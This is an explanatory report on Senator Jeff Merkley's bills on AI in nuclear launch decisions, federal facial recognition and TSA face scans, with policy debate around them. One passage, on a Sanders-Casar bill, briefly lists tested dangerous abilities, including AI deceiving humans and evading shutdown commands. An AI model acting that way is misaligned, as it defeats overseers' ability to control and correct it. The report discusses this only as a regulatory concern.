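# Jeff Merkley's bills on AI in nuclear launch, facial recognition and elections

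## Who Jeff Merkley is and where he stands on AI

Jeff Merkley is a Democratic United States senator for Oregon. Since 2020 he has backed bills that would keep artificial intelligence from launching nuclear weapons, ban AI-made content that keeps people from voting, and restrict the government's use of facial recognition, which depends on AI. He introduced some of these bills himself and cosponsored others, most often those of Ed Markey, a Democratic senator for Massachusetts. None has become law in its own right.

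### Career

Merkley worked on weapons policy before entering politics. After earning a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton in 1982, he went to the Office of the Secretary of Defense on a federal fellowship and worked on the security of American military technology. He then joined the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that tells Congress what programs cost, where he analyzed nuclear weapons policies and programs. He has returned to that subject as a senator. In 1991 he moved home to Portland to run the local branch of Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity.

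He won a seat in the Oregon House of Representatives in 1998, became the Democrats' leader there after the 2003 session, and served as Speaker from 2007 to 2009. In 2008 he narrowly beat the sitting Republican senator, Gordon Smith, and has been in the US Senate since January 2009.

Merkley is the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on the Senate Budget Committee, according to the committee's *Merkley, Wyden Demand Answers from Kennedy, Oz* (2026). This is his most prominent post, but the committee mainly works on the yearly budget plan, and AI bills do not normally pass through it. His seats on two other committees are more relevant to his bills. The Rules and Administration Committee handles federal election law, and the Foreign Relations Committee handles arms-control treaties.

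On 3 November 2026, Merkley won a fourth term with about 58 percent of the vote, against 38.5 percent for David Brock Smith, a Republican state senator. It was the widest margin of his four Senate races. He has six more years to reintroduce any bills the current Congress doesn't pass.

### How a Senate bill advances

The senator who introduces a bill is its sponsor and leads the effort to pass it. A cosponsor formally adds their name in support. Cosponsoring does not oblige a senator to work for the bill, and a long list of cosponsors does not advance it by itself, though the list shows the leadership how many votes the bill already has.

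After introduction, a bill goes to a committee, and most bills get no further. The committee's chair, a member of the majority party, decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The majority leader then decides whether it gets time on the floor. The Senate can pass a bill in moments if nobody objects, but one objection forces a slower process, in which ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Merkley has long disliked this arrangement, and in 2011 he introduced a proposal to reform the filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to let debate end. The House must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto.

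Some measures reach the statute book as passengers. Congress often attaches them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law.

All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsor can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it starts again from the first step.

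| Bill | First introduced | Merkley's role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act | 2020 | Sponsor | 2020 bill lapsed in January 2021 |
| National Biometric Information Privacy Act | 2020 | Sponsor | 2020 bill lapsed in January 2021 |
| Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act | 2020 | Cosponsor (Markey leads) | Not enacted |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act | 2023 | Cosponsor (Markey leads) | 2023 bill lapsed in January 2025 |
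| Traveler Privacy Protection Act | 2023 | Sponsor | Reintroduced in 2025; not enacted |
| Eliminating BIAS Act | 2023 | Cosponsor (Markey leads) | Not enacted |
| FAIR Elections Act | 2024 | Sponsor | Not enacted |
| AI Civil Rights Act | 2024 | Cosponsor (Markey leads) | Reintroduced in 2025; not enacted |
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act | 2026 | Cosponsor (Markey leads) | Not enacted |

Merkley has spent the 119th Congress in the minority, so Republican chairs have decided which of his bills get a markup. Democrats take over the Senate in January, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, and Democratic chairs will then set the committees' agendas. The 60-vote threshold will remain, and Donald Trump will still be president. He has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, according to Cappelletti (2026) in the Associated Press story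 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A Democratic Senate therefore makes hearings and markups for Merkley's bills much more likely, but raises their chances of becoming law by less.

### The civil rights bills

Two of the Markey bills in the table deal with discrimination by software. The AI Civil Rights Act covers algorithms that make or shape important decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. It would ban companies from offering or using such algorithms if they discriminate by race, sex, disability or another protected trait. If harm is plausible, an independent auditor would have to examine the system before release, and further checks would follow once it was in use. The bill also includes a private right of action, which would let people harmed by a violation sue without waiting for the government to act.

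The Eliminating BIAS (Bias in Algorithmic Systems) Act would require every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI to have a civil rights office with staff who work on algorithmic discrimination. Those offices would report to Congress.

Merkley's record is easy to confuse with Markey's because Markey led so many of these bills. The *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of Congress, contains at least one such error. Its 3 June 2025 issue prints a floor speech on state AI laws under Merkley's name, but Markey's own release shows that Markey gave it. The speech is therefore not evidence of Merkley's views on state AI laws.

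### The call for an "FDA" for AI

Merkley made his broadest statement about AI regulation in September 2026, which an Oregon television station reported in *Sen. Jeff Merkley calls for FDA-style federal oversight of AI safety* (Merison, 2026). He said experts at a recent briefing had recommended a regulator similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves new drugs. He agreed, saying, "You need the equivalent of FDA controlling new drugs."

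He was probably talking about a briefing that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator for Vermont, had arranged for his colleagues. Merkley spoke on Wednesday 16 September. A week earlier, Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, had reported that the briefing was scheduled for four o'clock that afternoon. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. The content also fits, because Tegmark told reporters after the briefing that he wanted an "FDA for AI", according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.

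That is good circumstantial evidence and no more. No published list of attendees puts Merkley in the room. Sanders's invitation described the briefing as private, so the public depends on participants for an account of what the experts recommended. Hickok and Rotenberg object to exactly this way of working. Their main target is Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, who in 2023 held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, and they want his successor or Schumer himself to do better. (Merkley has said he would like Chris Van Hollen of Maryland to lead the new majority.)

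Merkley sits on the appropriations subcommittee that funds the FDA, the agency he was invoking. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the FDA evidence that the drug is safe and works for a stated purpose, and the FDA must approve it. Applying the same rule to AI would go well beyond the AI Civil Rights Act, under which auditors look for discrimination but no agency has to approve a system before its release.

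### Two other proposals from the same month

A week after Merkley's remark, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled a bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would write safety rules. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and need its final approval before deploying them publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is quite close to how the FDA regulates drugs, since it also reviews a company's plans before the first trials on people.

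The rest of the bill has no counterpart at the FDA. It would pause development of advanced AI until the new department was running and had its rules in place, and it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Even a machine only as capable as a person would therefore be banned. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

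At the same time, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting a much narrower bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", and that congressional sources thought it the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Less than a month later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz had conceded by 29 September that there was no agreement on the text. He said any markup would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Since a committee chair and the majority leader could not get their bill to a markup, it is unsurprising that a minority senator's bills have progressed slowly.

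Merkley is not known to have endorsed either proposal. Press coverage names Sanders and Casar as the sponsors of the first, and Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune as the senators behind the second. Merkley is close to Sanders and was the only senator to endorse him for president in 2016. But someone can want an agency that approves AI systems and still oppose a permanent ban on some of them, and Merkley's remark does not show whether he would support such a ban.

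### The case against an approval agency

The most common objection is that if American companies must wait for permission while Chinese companies carry on, the United States will lose its lead and the dangerous systems will be built anyway. Cappelletti calls this one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. Trump made a blunter version of it in September, when he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

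Sanders replies that the two countries will have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did when they negotiated a nuclear treaty. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would begin without waiting for them. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry object to that order. Casar responded that no other industry is governed only by voluntary commitments based on how much risk it is willing to take. That is a fair argument for binding rules, but it doesn't answer the question about China.

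This objection applies less to an agency of the kind Merkley described than to a pause, because the agency would delay particular releases while research continued. The downside would depend on how long a review took. Even some people who share Sanders's worry want something milder than his bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

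The drug analogy has its own weakness. A trial can test whether a drug works for its stated use and what harm it does, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use to test, and users keep finding new uses after its release. The usual alternative is to test for dangerous abilities, as the Sanders-Casar bill does. Its list includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and evading shutdown commands. A regulator could at least examine a model for those abilities, although a pass would show only that the examiners had failed to elicit them.

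## Keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons

Merkley's interest in nuclear weapons dates from his years as an analyst, long before his interest in AI. He and Markey co-chair the Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control Working Group, whose members come from both chambers of Congress. Two bills he has backed would give Congress a vote on nuclear decisions that a president can now make largely alone.

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would stop a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had authorized it. Currently, the president alone can order a strike, whether or not an enemy has attacked. Markey leads the bill in the Senate, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, leads it in the House. Merkley cosponsored the 2023 version, according to the Council for a Livable World, an advocacy group that works to reduce nuclear threats. Markey and Lieu reintroduced the bill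 in January 2025.

Merkley had a larger role in the No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act. He and Markey reintroduced it in March 2026, as his office announced in *Senators Markey, Merkley Reintroduce Legislation to Restrict Saudi Access to Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Agreements to share civilian nuclear technology normally take effect unless Congress votes to block them, but this bill would require Congress to approve any such agreement with Saudi Arabia. Merkley objected that the deal Trump was pursuing would reportedly let the Saudis enrich uranium and reprocess reactor fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb, and avoid inspections at many of their sites. Neither bill has become law.

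Both bills are based on the assumption that a person makes the decision, and they address how few people have to agree. Markey's 2023 bill on AI addresses the possibility that no person would decide.

### What the 2023 bill would have banned

Markey introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (S. 1394) on 1 May 2023. Merkley cosponsored it from the day it was introduced, as did Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. No Republican senator cosponsored it. Lieu had introduced the same bill in the House a few days earlier with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican.

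More than half of the text is explanation. It opens with nine findings on the laws of war, the likely effects of a large nuclear war, and existing promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. One finding repeats an argument by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. Another cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress had created. The commission wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

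A "sense of Congress", or formal statement of opinion, follows the findings. Congress would declare that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control cannot properly comply with international humanitarian law. Neither the findings nor the statement would be legally binding.

Section 4, the binding part, would prohibit spending federal money to use an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control, if the purpose is to launch a nuclear weapon or "to select or engage targets for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon". The prohibition would apply in every fiscal year, so Congress would not have to renew it.

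Its reach depends on two definitions:

- An **autonomous weapons system** is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, in whatever version was in force when the bill became law. The Pentagon could not shrink the ban later by rewriting its directive.
- **Meaningful human control** is human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

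The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in Section 4, despite the bill's title. The ban would apply to a crude tripwire that fired missiles whenever a sensor detected an explosion, even if it contained no AI. It would apply to an AI model, however capable, only if the model was part of a weapon that could fire. The ban covers only use, so the Pentagon could still research, build and test an autonomous launch system.

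### Which systems the ban would reach

The bill would clearly forbid using a system that detected an attack and fired missiles by itself, which is the case the sponsors had in mind. The ban would probably apply even if people made many of the decisions beforehand. Suppose officers chose the targets years in advance and the president switched the system on during a crisis, after which a computer would fire if its sensors detected an attack. People would have controlled the targets and the manner of use, but the computer would have determined the time, and the definition requires human control of that too. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that the president chose the time by switching the system on, a strained reading that the text doesn't expressly rule out.

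The ban would not cover AI that only gives advice. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Once officers have detected and assessed an attack, the president may have only minutes to respond. Suppose an AI system combined the satellite and radar data, concluded that an attack was under way and recommended a particular retaliation. Because the system could not fire anything, it would not be an autonomous weapons system. Even the clause about selecting targets would not cover a program that only draws up the target list, because the clause applies only to autonomous weapons systems, which must be able to engage targets as well as select them.

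Suppose a person must approve each launch but in practice approves whatever the machine proposes. The weapon cannot fire without that approval, so again it does not meet the Pentagon's definition and is legal under the bill. Its legality would not depend on whether the approval amounted to meaningful human control. Even if it did, the bill would offer little guidance, because it lists what a person must control without specifying how much time, information or independence control requires.

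"Human in the loop" is a different standard from the bill's "meaningful human control," although people often treat them as equivalent. Meaningful human control requires a person to decide the target, time, place and manner. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised that a person would take part in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this human-in-the-loop policy to the warnings and advice that reach the president. The policy therefore covers more of the process than the bill does, but it demands less of the person at each step.

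| Case | 2023 bill | Human-in-the-loop policy |
|---|---|---|
| A system launches by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI detects an attack and recommends a response to the president | Allowed | Allowed if people take part in the steps critical to that advice |
| A person approves whatever the machine proposes | Allowed | Allowed, at least on paper |

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* also describes a person "on the loop", who can stop an automated action that would otherwise go ahead without their input. A nuclear launch system supervised this way would probably be illegal under the bill, because being able to stop the machine is not the same as choosing its targets.

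### Objections to the bill

Pentagon policy already required a human role in nuclear launch decisions, but the bill's supporters argued that a policy is easy to change. Markey's press release, reprinted by Framingham Source, presented the bill as protection against any future policy that let AI make launch decisions. The Council for a Livable World endorsed it as a way to write the existing rule into law. An administration can replace its predecessor's nuclear policy without asking Congress and can keep some of the details classified, whereas repealing a statute takes a public vote in Congress.

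The policy has so far survived a change of party in the White House. In May 2026 the Trump administration told other members of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". That makes the bill less urgent, but it also suggests that the bill would require the military to change very little.

A second complaint is that a ban on spending money for AI nuclear launches would be symbolic. No court could step in during the few minutes before a launch, and the bill contains no penalties. The ban would have to work earlier, by influencing the officials who plan and buy weapons. They would have trouble justifying a system that nobody could lawfully use, and under federal budget law, officials who spend money on something Congress has prohibited may face penalties. Restricting spending also puts Congress on firmer constitutional ground, since a president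 might claim that, as commander in chief, he alone decides how to use the country's weapons. Still, a ban on building or deploying these systems would be stronger than a ban on using them.

Some experts doubted that the danger deserved so much attention. In *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*, Thalen quoted Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who called the risk "generally overplayed". Stewart saw one practical benefit, though, that American restraint might persuade adversaries to adopt similar policies. Nina Schick, a writer on generative AI, thought the bill important but worried that lawmakers would neglect AI products already affecting hundreds of millions of people.

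The bill's failure to address AI advice and warnings is a more serious weakness. A president trusting a false warning from a usually reliable AI system is probably a likelier route to nuclear war than a computer with launch authority, which no nuclear power says it wants. But banning AI from warning systems could backfire if AI turned out to be better than older software at recognizing false alarms. More useful rules would cover how officers test the system, what evidence they show the president, and whether anyone independently checks its conclusions. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have no agreed limits or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations.

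A few strategists have argued that the United States may need what the bill would forbid. In a 2019 essay, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles were shrinking the time between detecting an attack and being hit by it, and that a president might soon not have time to decide how to respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance. The title refers to a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Their case rests on deterrence, because an enemy that thinks it can destroy the American command before anyone gives an order might be tempted to try.

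But warning systems can give false alarms. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. A machine following preset rules might have treated the warning as real. The United States also keeps nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea, so it can retaliate after an attack has landed and does not need to respond within minutes. Their crews still need an order to fire, however, and Lowther and McGiffin's argument has some force if an attack could kill everyone able to give one. But the government can reduce that danger by protecting its communications and the officials in the line of succession, without accepting the risk that a computer starts a nuclear war by mistake.

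### From the 2023 bill to Section 1638

Congress did not pass the bill, though some websites state that it did in 2023. LegiScan (2023), a service that tracks legislation, records only that the Senate sent S. 1394 to the Armed Services Committee on the day Markey introduced it. Merkley does not sit on that committee. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

In July 2023, Markey had already filed more than a dozen amendments to that year's NDAA, including one based on the launch bill (Fox News, 2023). That amendment did not become law. The coverage mentions Markey but not Merkley.

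In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The national security commission had recommended seeking this kind of commitment from China, but it was a political statement, with no inspections and no agreed definition of control. Agreement with Russia on the wording of the 2023 bill would be harder to get. Russia accepts the principle of human control over weapons but opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that it has no clear definition in international law.

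A month after the Biden-Xi statement, Congress put a version of the principle into the NDAA for fiscal 2025. AGORA's online archive of AI laws reproduces the full text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person must actively do, so a launch cannot go ahead merely because nobody stopped it.

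Section 1638 became law, unlike the 2023 bill, but it is much weaker than a ban. It states a policy without prohibiting any system or cutting off its funding, and it does not define its terms. It protects human action in carrying out the president's decision but leaves open how much AI may shape the decision itself. In the same section, Congress welcomed the use of AI to strengthen early-warning networks. The section's policy goes further than the 2023 bill in one respect, by also covering AI that checks whether an order really came from the command authorities.

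Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the provision as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. That description overstates the strength of the phrase "should not compromise". Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, credited Markey, Lieu and Sara Jacobs, a Democratic representative from California, as its champions in Congress, but did not include Merkley.

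### The proposals of 2026

Markey does not appear to have reintroduced the AI launch bill. The Council for a Livable World's *Key National Security Legislation 2025-2026* includes his first-strike bill but not the AI launch bill, which was on the group's 2023 list. The newer list is selective, so the omission is not proof. Other senators included the idea in broader bills on military AI in 2026.

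Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, in March. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill would prohibit this directly rather than by limiting spending, whether or not the AI was part of an autonomous weapon. It would also restrict the use of AI to monitor people in the United States and to apply lethal force. The secretary of defense could waive the rule on lethal autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, but not the nuclear rule. Slotkin also called for the military to adopt AI aggressively. Merkley is not known to have cosponsored her bill.

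Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June without cosponsors. The bill covers nuclear targeting as well as launch, classing both as "high-consequence" uses of AI. Before the military deployed AI for such a use, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic testing and a legal review.

Her bill also comes closest to addressing the problem of a person who approves everything the system recommends. It would require each high-consequence system to have an accountable human decision-maker who is trained in its limits and failures, can override it in practice and, as far as technically feasible, has enough information to understand its recommendations. These requirements could not make a frightened president skeptical, but they would give his advisers better grounds to question the system.

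The proposal that has gone furthest is in the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027. The Armed Services Committee finished its markup on 10 June, and its draft would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces that idea to the 2023 bill but finds that most of the draft's AI language follows a newer bill by Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language. The article does not mention Merkley.

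The committee's ban is simpler than the one Merkley cosponsored, and in some ways better. It covers the decision itself, so it does not depend on whether a machine counts as an autonomous weapons system. But it has nothing like the 2023 clause on selecting targets, and the Arms Control Association points out that it would not stop the military from using AI for nuclear targeting. AI could still recommend a launch, and a person could approve it without much thought.

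Other parts of the draft might reduce that last risk. They would require military AI systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, keep records of how they selected targets, and include a way for people to take over. The draft would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Directive 3000.09 already uses and that has long lacked a clear definition. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that the measures before Congress leave important gaps in the protection of civilians.

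Senate Democrats then blocked the NDAA on 14 July over an issue unrelated to AI, in protest at Trump's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. According to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass.

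The defense bill was still unfinished on 7 December. According to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026), senators were about to release a new text and wanted to combine it with a stopgap funding bill and other legislation, but House Republican leaders preferred to pass the funding first and perhaps take up the defense bill a week later. Negotiators could still drop the launch ban. If the two chambers do not agree on a bill before 3 January 2027, the whole bill, including the ban, will lapse.

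## Limiting government use of facial recognition

Bills on facial recognition meet more resistance than the nuclear bills, which would forbid something the Pentagon says it does not intend to do. Federal agencies already use facial recognition every day and would have to give some of it up. Since 2020 Merkley has backed moratoriums on almost all federal use. His narrower bill on face scans at airport security has Republican support and has come closer to a committee vote.

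### Verification and identification

Facial recognition software converts a photo of a face into a set of numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers from another photo. If the similarity passes a threshold the operator has set, the software reports a match. The numbers are biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or voice that can be used to recognize a person.

Face verification checks one face against one claimed identity, as when an airport camera compares a traveler with the photo on her driver's license. Face identification searches for a face among many, as when police compare a still from a store's security camera with millions of license photos.

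Both can produce false negatives, which are failures to match two photos of the same person, and false positives, which are matches between two different people. A false negative at an airport usually means an officer has to check the traveler's ID by eye, while a false positive in a police search can lead police to jail an innocent person.

Identification also creates more chances for false positives. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers. The risk is small for a single comparison, but searching 10 million photos at the same threshold would produce about 100 wrong matches. Police can raise the threshold or have someone review the results, but a database that large may well contain a person who looks very much like the suspect.

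### The moratorium bills

Merkley introduced the Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act in February 2020 with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. It would have placed a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition until Congress passed a law specifying the permitted uses. A commission would have had 18 months to recommend those uses. Merkley's office explained in *Merkley, Booker Introduce Legislation to Prohibit Irresponsible Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that law enforcement could still have used the technology with a warrant. State and local governments could also have kept using it, but could not have bought it with federal money.

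The warrant exception would have required a judge to decide whether there was good reason for a search, but it would not have made the resulting match more accurate.

Another of Merkley's 2020 bills, the National Biometric Information Privacy Act, would have required companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data.

Markey's Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Merkley cosponsored, is much broader than the Ethical Use Act. Markey introduced it in June 2020 and reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. The 2021 version would have banned federal use of facial recognition and other biometric technologies, including voice and gait recognition, until Congress passed a law lifting the ban. Courts could not have admitted evidence gathered in violation of the ban. People whose biometric data an agency misused could have sued, and state attorneys general could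 also have enforced the law.

The bill would also have withheld federal grants from states, cities and police forces that did not adopt their own moratoriums. Congress cannot order a state to pass a law, so it often attaches conditions to money instead. A state that refused would have lost the grants but could have kept using facial recognition.

Accounts differ on who led the bill. In 2021, Merkley's office said in *Merkley, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial Recognition, Other Biometric Technology* that he "led a group of eight lawmakers" in introducing it. But Markey was the formal sponsor, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP called him the lead sponsor in *US lawmakers reintroduce bill on biometric surveillance moratorium*. In 2023, Representative Pramila Jayapal's office named Jayapal and Markey as the leaders of that year's version in *Jayapal, Markey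 Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial Recognition*, and listed Merkley among those who joined them.

Markey, Merkley and three House Democrats reintroduced the moratorium on 25 September 2026, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). That left Congress little more than three months to pass it.

### Error rates and wrongful arrests

Both of Merkley's announcements cite a December 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition software. According to the announcements, the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and Black people than white men. That figure describes the worst disparities among many algorithms. A hundredfold difference may have little practical effect if both error rates are very small and the software makes one comparison,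 but it matters much more in a search of millions of photos.

Facial recognition performed better in more recent federal tests. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed in Senate* reports that false positive rates were below 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, and that cameras captured a usable image of more than 99 percent of people in every demographic group. But a usable image can still be matched incorrectly, and false negatives remained a concern for people of color, women and older adults.

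These results are good evidence that verification can work well with a cooperative traveler and a clear photo, but much weaker evidence about police searches, which often start with a poor image. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software matched a blurry picture of a shoplifter to his old license photo. In his 2021 announcement, Merkley counted three Black men wrongfully arrested because of false matches. By April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests, according to the Ban the Scan campaign's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. Mills reports that the ACLU filed two wrongful-arrest lawsuits in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida.

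The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many wrongful arrests went unnoticed. The software is also not solely to blame, since in each case officers decided that a match and whatever else they had were enough for an arrest.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group for security technology companies, opposed the moratorium as a blanket ban. It argued that facial recognition helps police find missing children and trafficking victims, and that the best algorithms show very little difference between demographic groups. It wanted Congress to regulate particular uses instead.

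Some supporters of the moratorium reject that alternative. Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future said that lobbyists were seeking weak rules so that companies could keep selling to the police, and that the technology "can't be effectively regulated". Sandra Fulton of Free Press Action argued that even accurate software would most harm Black and brown people, whom police already watch more closely.

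The association is right that a total ban would stop searches for kidnapped children as well as for protesters. But better accuracy does not answer Fulton's objection, because software that never made a mistake would be even more effective for tracking people. The Ethical Use Act dealt with this dispute better than Markey's bill, since its warrant exception would have allowed urgent criminal searches while Congress wrote permanent rules.

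### From a ban on airport scans to a consent rule

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, has been testing face scans since 2018. Merkley introduced the first Traveler Privacy Protection Act in November 2023 with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would have stopped the TSA from expanding its program, repealed the agency's authority to explore the technology, and given it three months to end the scans and dispose of the data. In his office's announcement, *In Midst of Busy Travel Season, Merkley, Kennedy, Colleagues Sound Alarm*, Merkley called the program "a precursor to a full-blown national surveillance state". The bill lapsed in January 2025.

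Merkley introduced a new version, S. 1691, on 8 May 2025. It would let the TSA keep scanning faces but give passengers a choice. Kennedy and Roger Marshall of Kansas, the two Republicans on the 2023 bill, signed on again, and a third Republican, Steve Daines of Montana, joined them. Sanders and Warren, who had backed the ban, were not among the original cosponsors.

| | Ethical Use Act (2020) | Moratorium Act (2021 version) | Traveler Privacy Protection Act (2025 version) |
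|---|---|---|---|
| Merkley's role | Sponsor | Cosponsor | Sponsor |
| Who would have to comply | Federal agencies | Federal agencies, and states that want certain grants | The TSA |
| Technology | Facial recognition | Facial recognition and other biometrics | Facial recognition |
| Main use still allowed | Searches under a warrant | State use, at the cost of grants | Identity checks at checkpoints, with a choice for passengers |

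### What would happen at the checkpoint

Under the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025*, a passenger's rights would depend on whether she belonged to a trusted-traveler program such as PreCheck, which gives members faster screening after the government has vetted them.

The ordinary passenger would show her license or passport, and the officer would check it without scanning her face. The TSA could offer a scan, but signs and spoken announcements would have to explain the choice as she approached the desk and again when she reached it. She would have to agree clearly before every scan. Standing in line or accepting general terms of service would not count as consent. If she agreed, the software could compare her face only with the photo on her ID, and the TSA would have to delete the data as soon as it had confirmed who she was.

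The bill would let the TSA make face scans the default for trusted travelers. When travelers enrolled or renewed, the agency would have to tell them how it would use, store, share and delete their biometric data. Airport signs and announcements would have to tell them they could opt out, without encouraging either choice. If they opted out, an officer would check their ID and collect no biometric data. If they accepted the scan, the TSA could compare their face with an image the government already held. It would have to delete the data within 24 hours after the scheduled departure, even if the flight left late.

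Neither passenger could face extra screening or worse treatment for refusing. The TSA could keep some trusted travelers' images for up to 90 days to test its software, but only images from a separate screening area, and only after telling the travelers. It would have to dispose of older data that the new rules would not have let it collect or keep within 90 days of the bill's passage. Every year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would have to report on how well the system worked, including its errors and any bias.

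The text needed more work. It exempts ordinary passengers who arrive without acceptable ID from the opt-in rule, but leaves unclear whether the TSA could require them to accept a scan or could not scan them at all. It also creates a subsection (m) but then refers several times to a subsection (n). A markup is the usual place to fix such mistakes.

### The dispute over airport scans

The same month, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published a 125-page report on the TSA's program. Both sides found support in it. The staff described high accuracy in federal tests but found weaknesses in transparency, consent and accountability. Their recommendations included keeping scans voluntary, training officers to respect a refusal, preventing other uses of the data and storing less of it.

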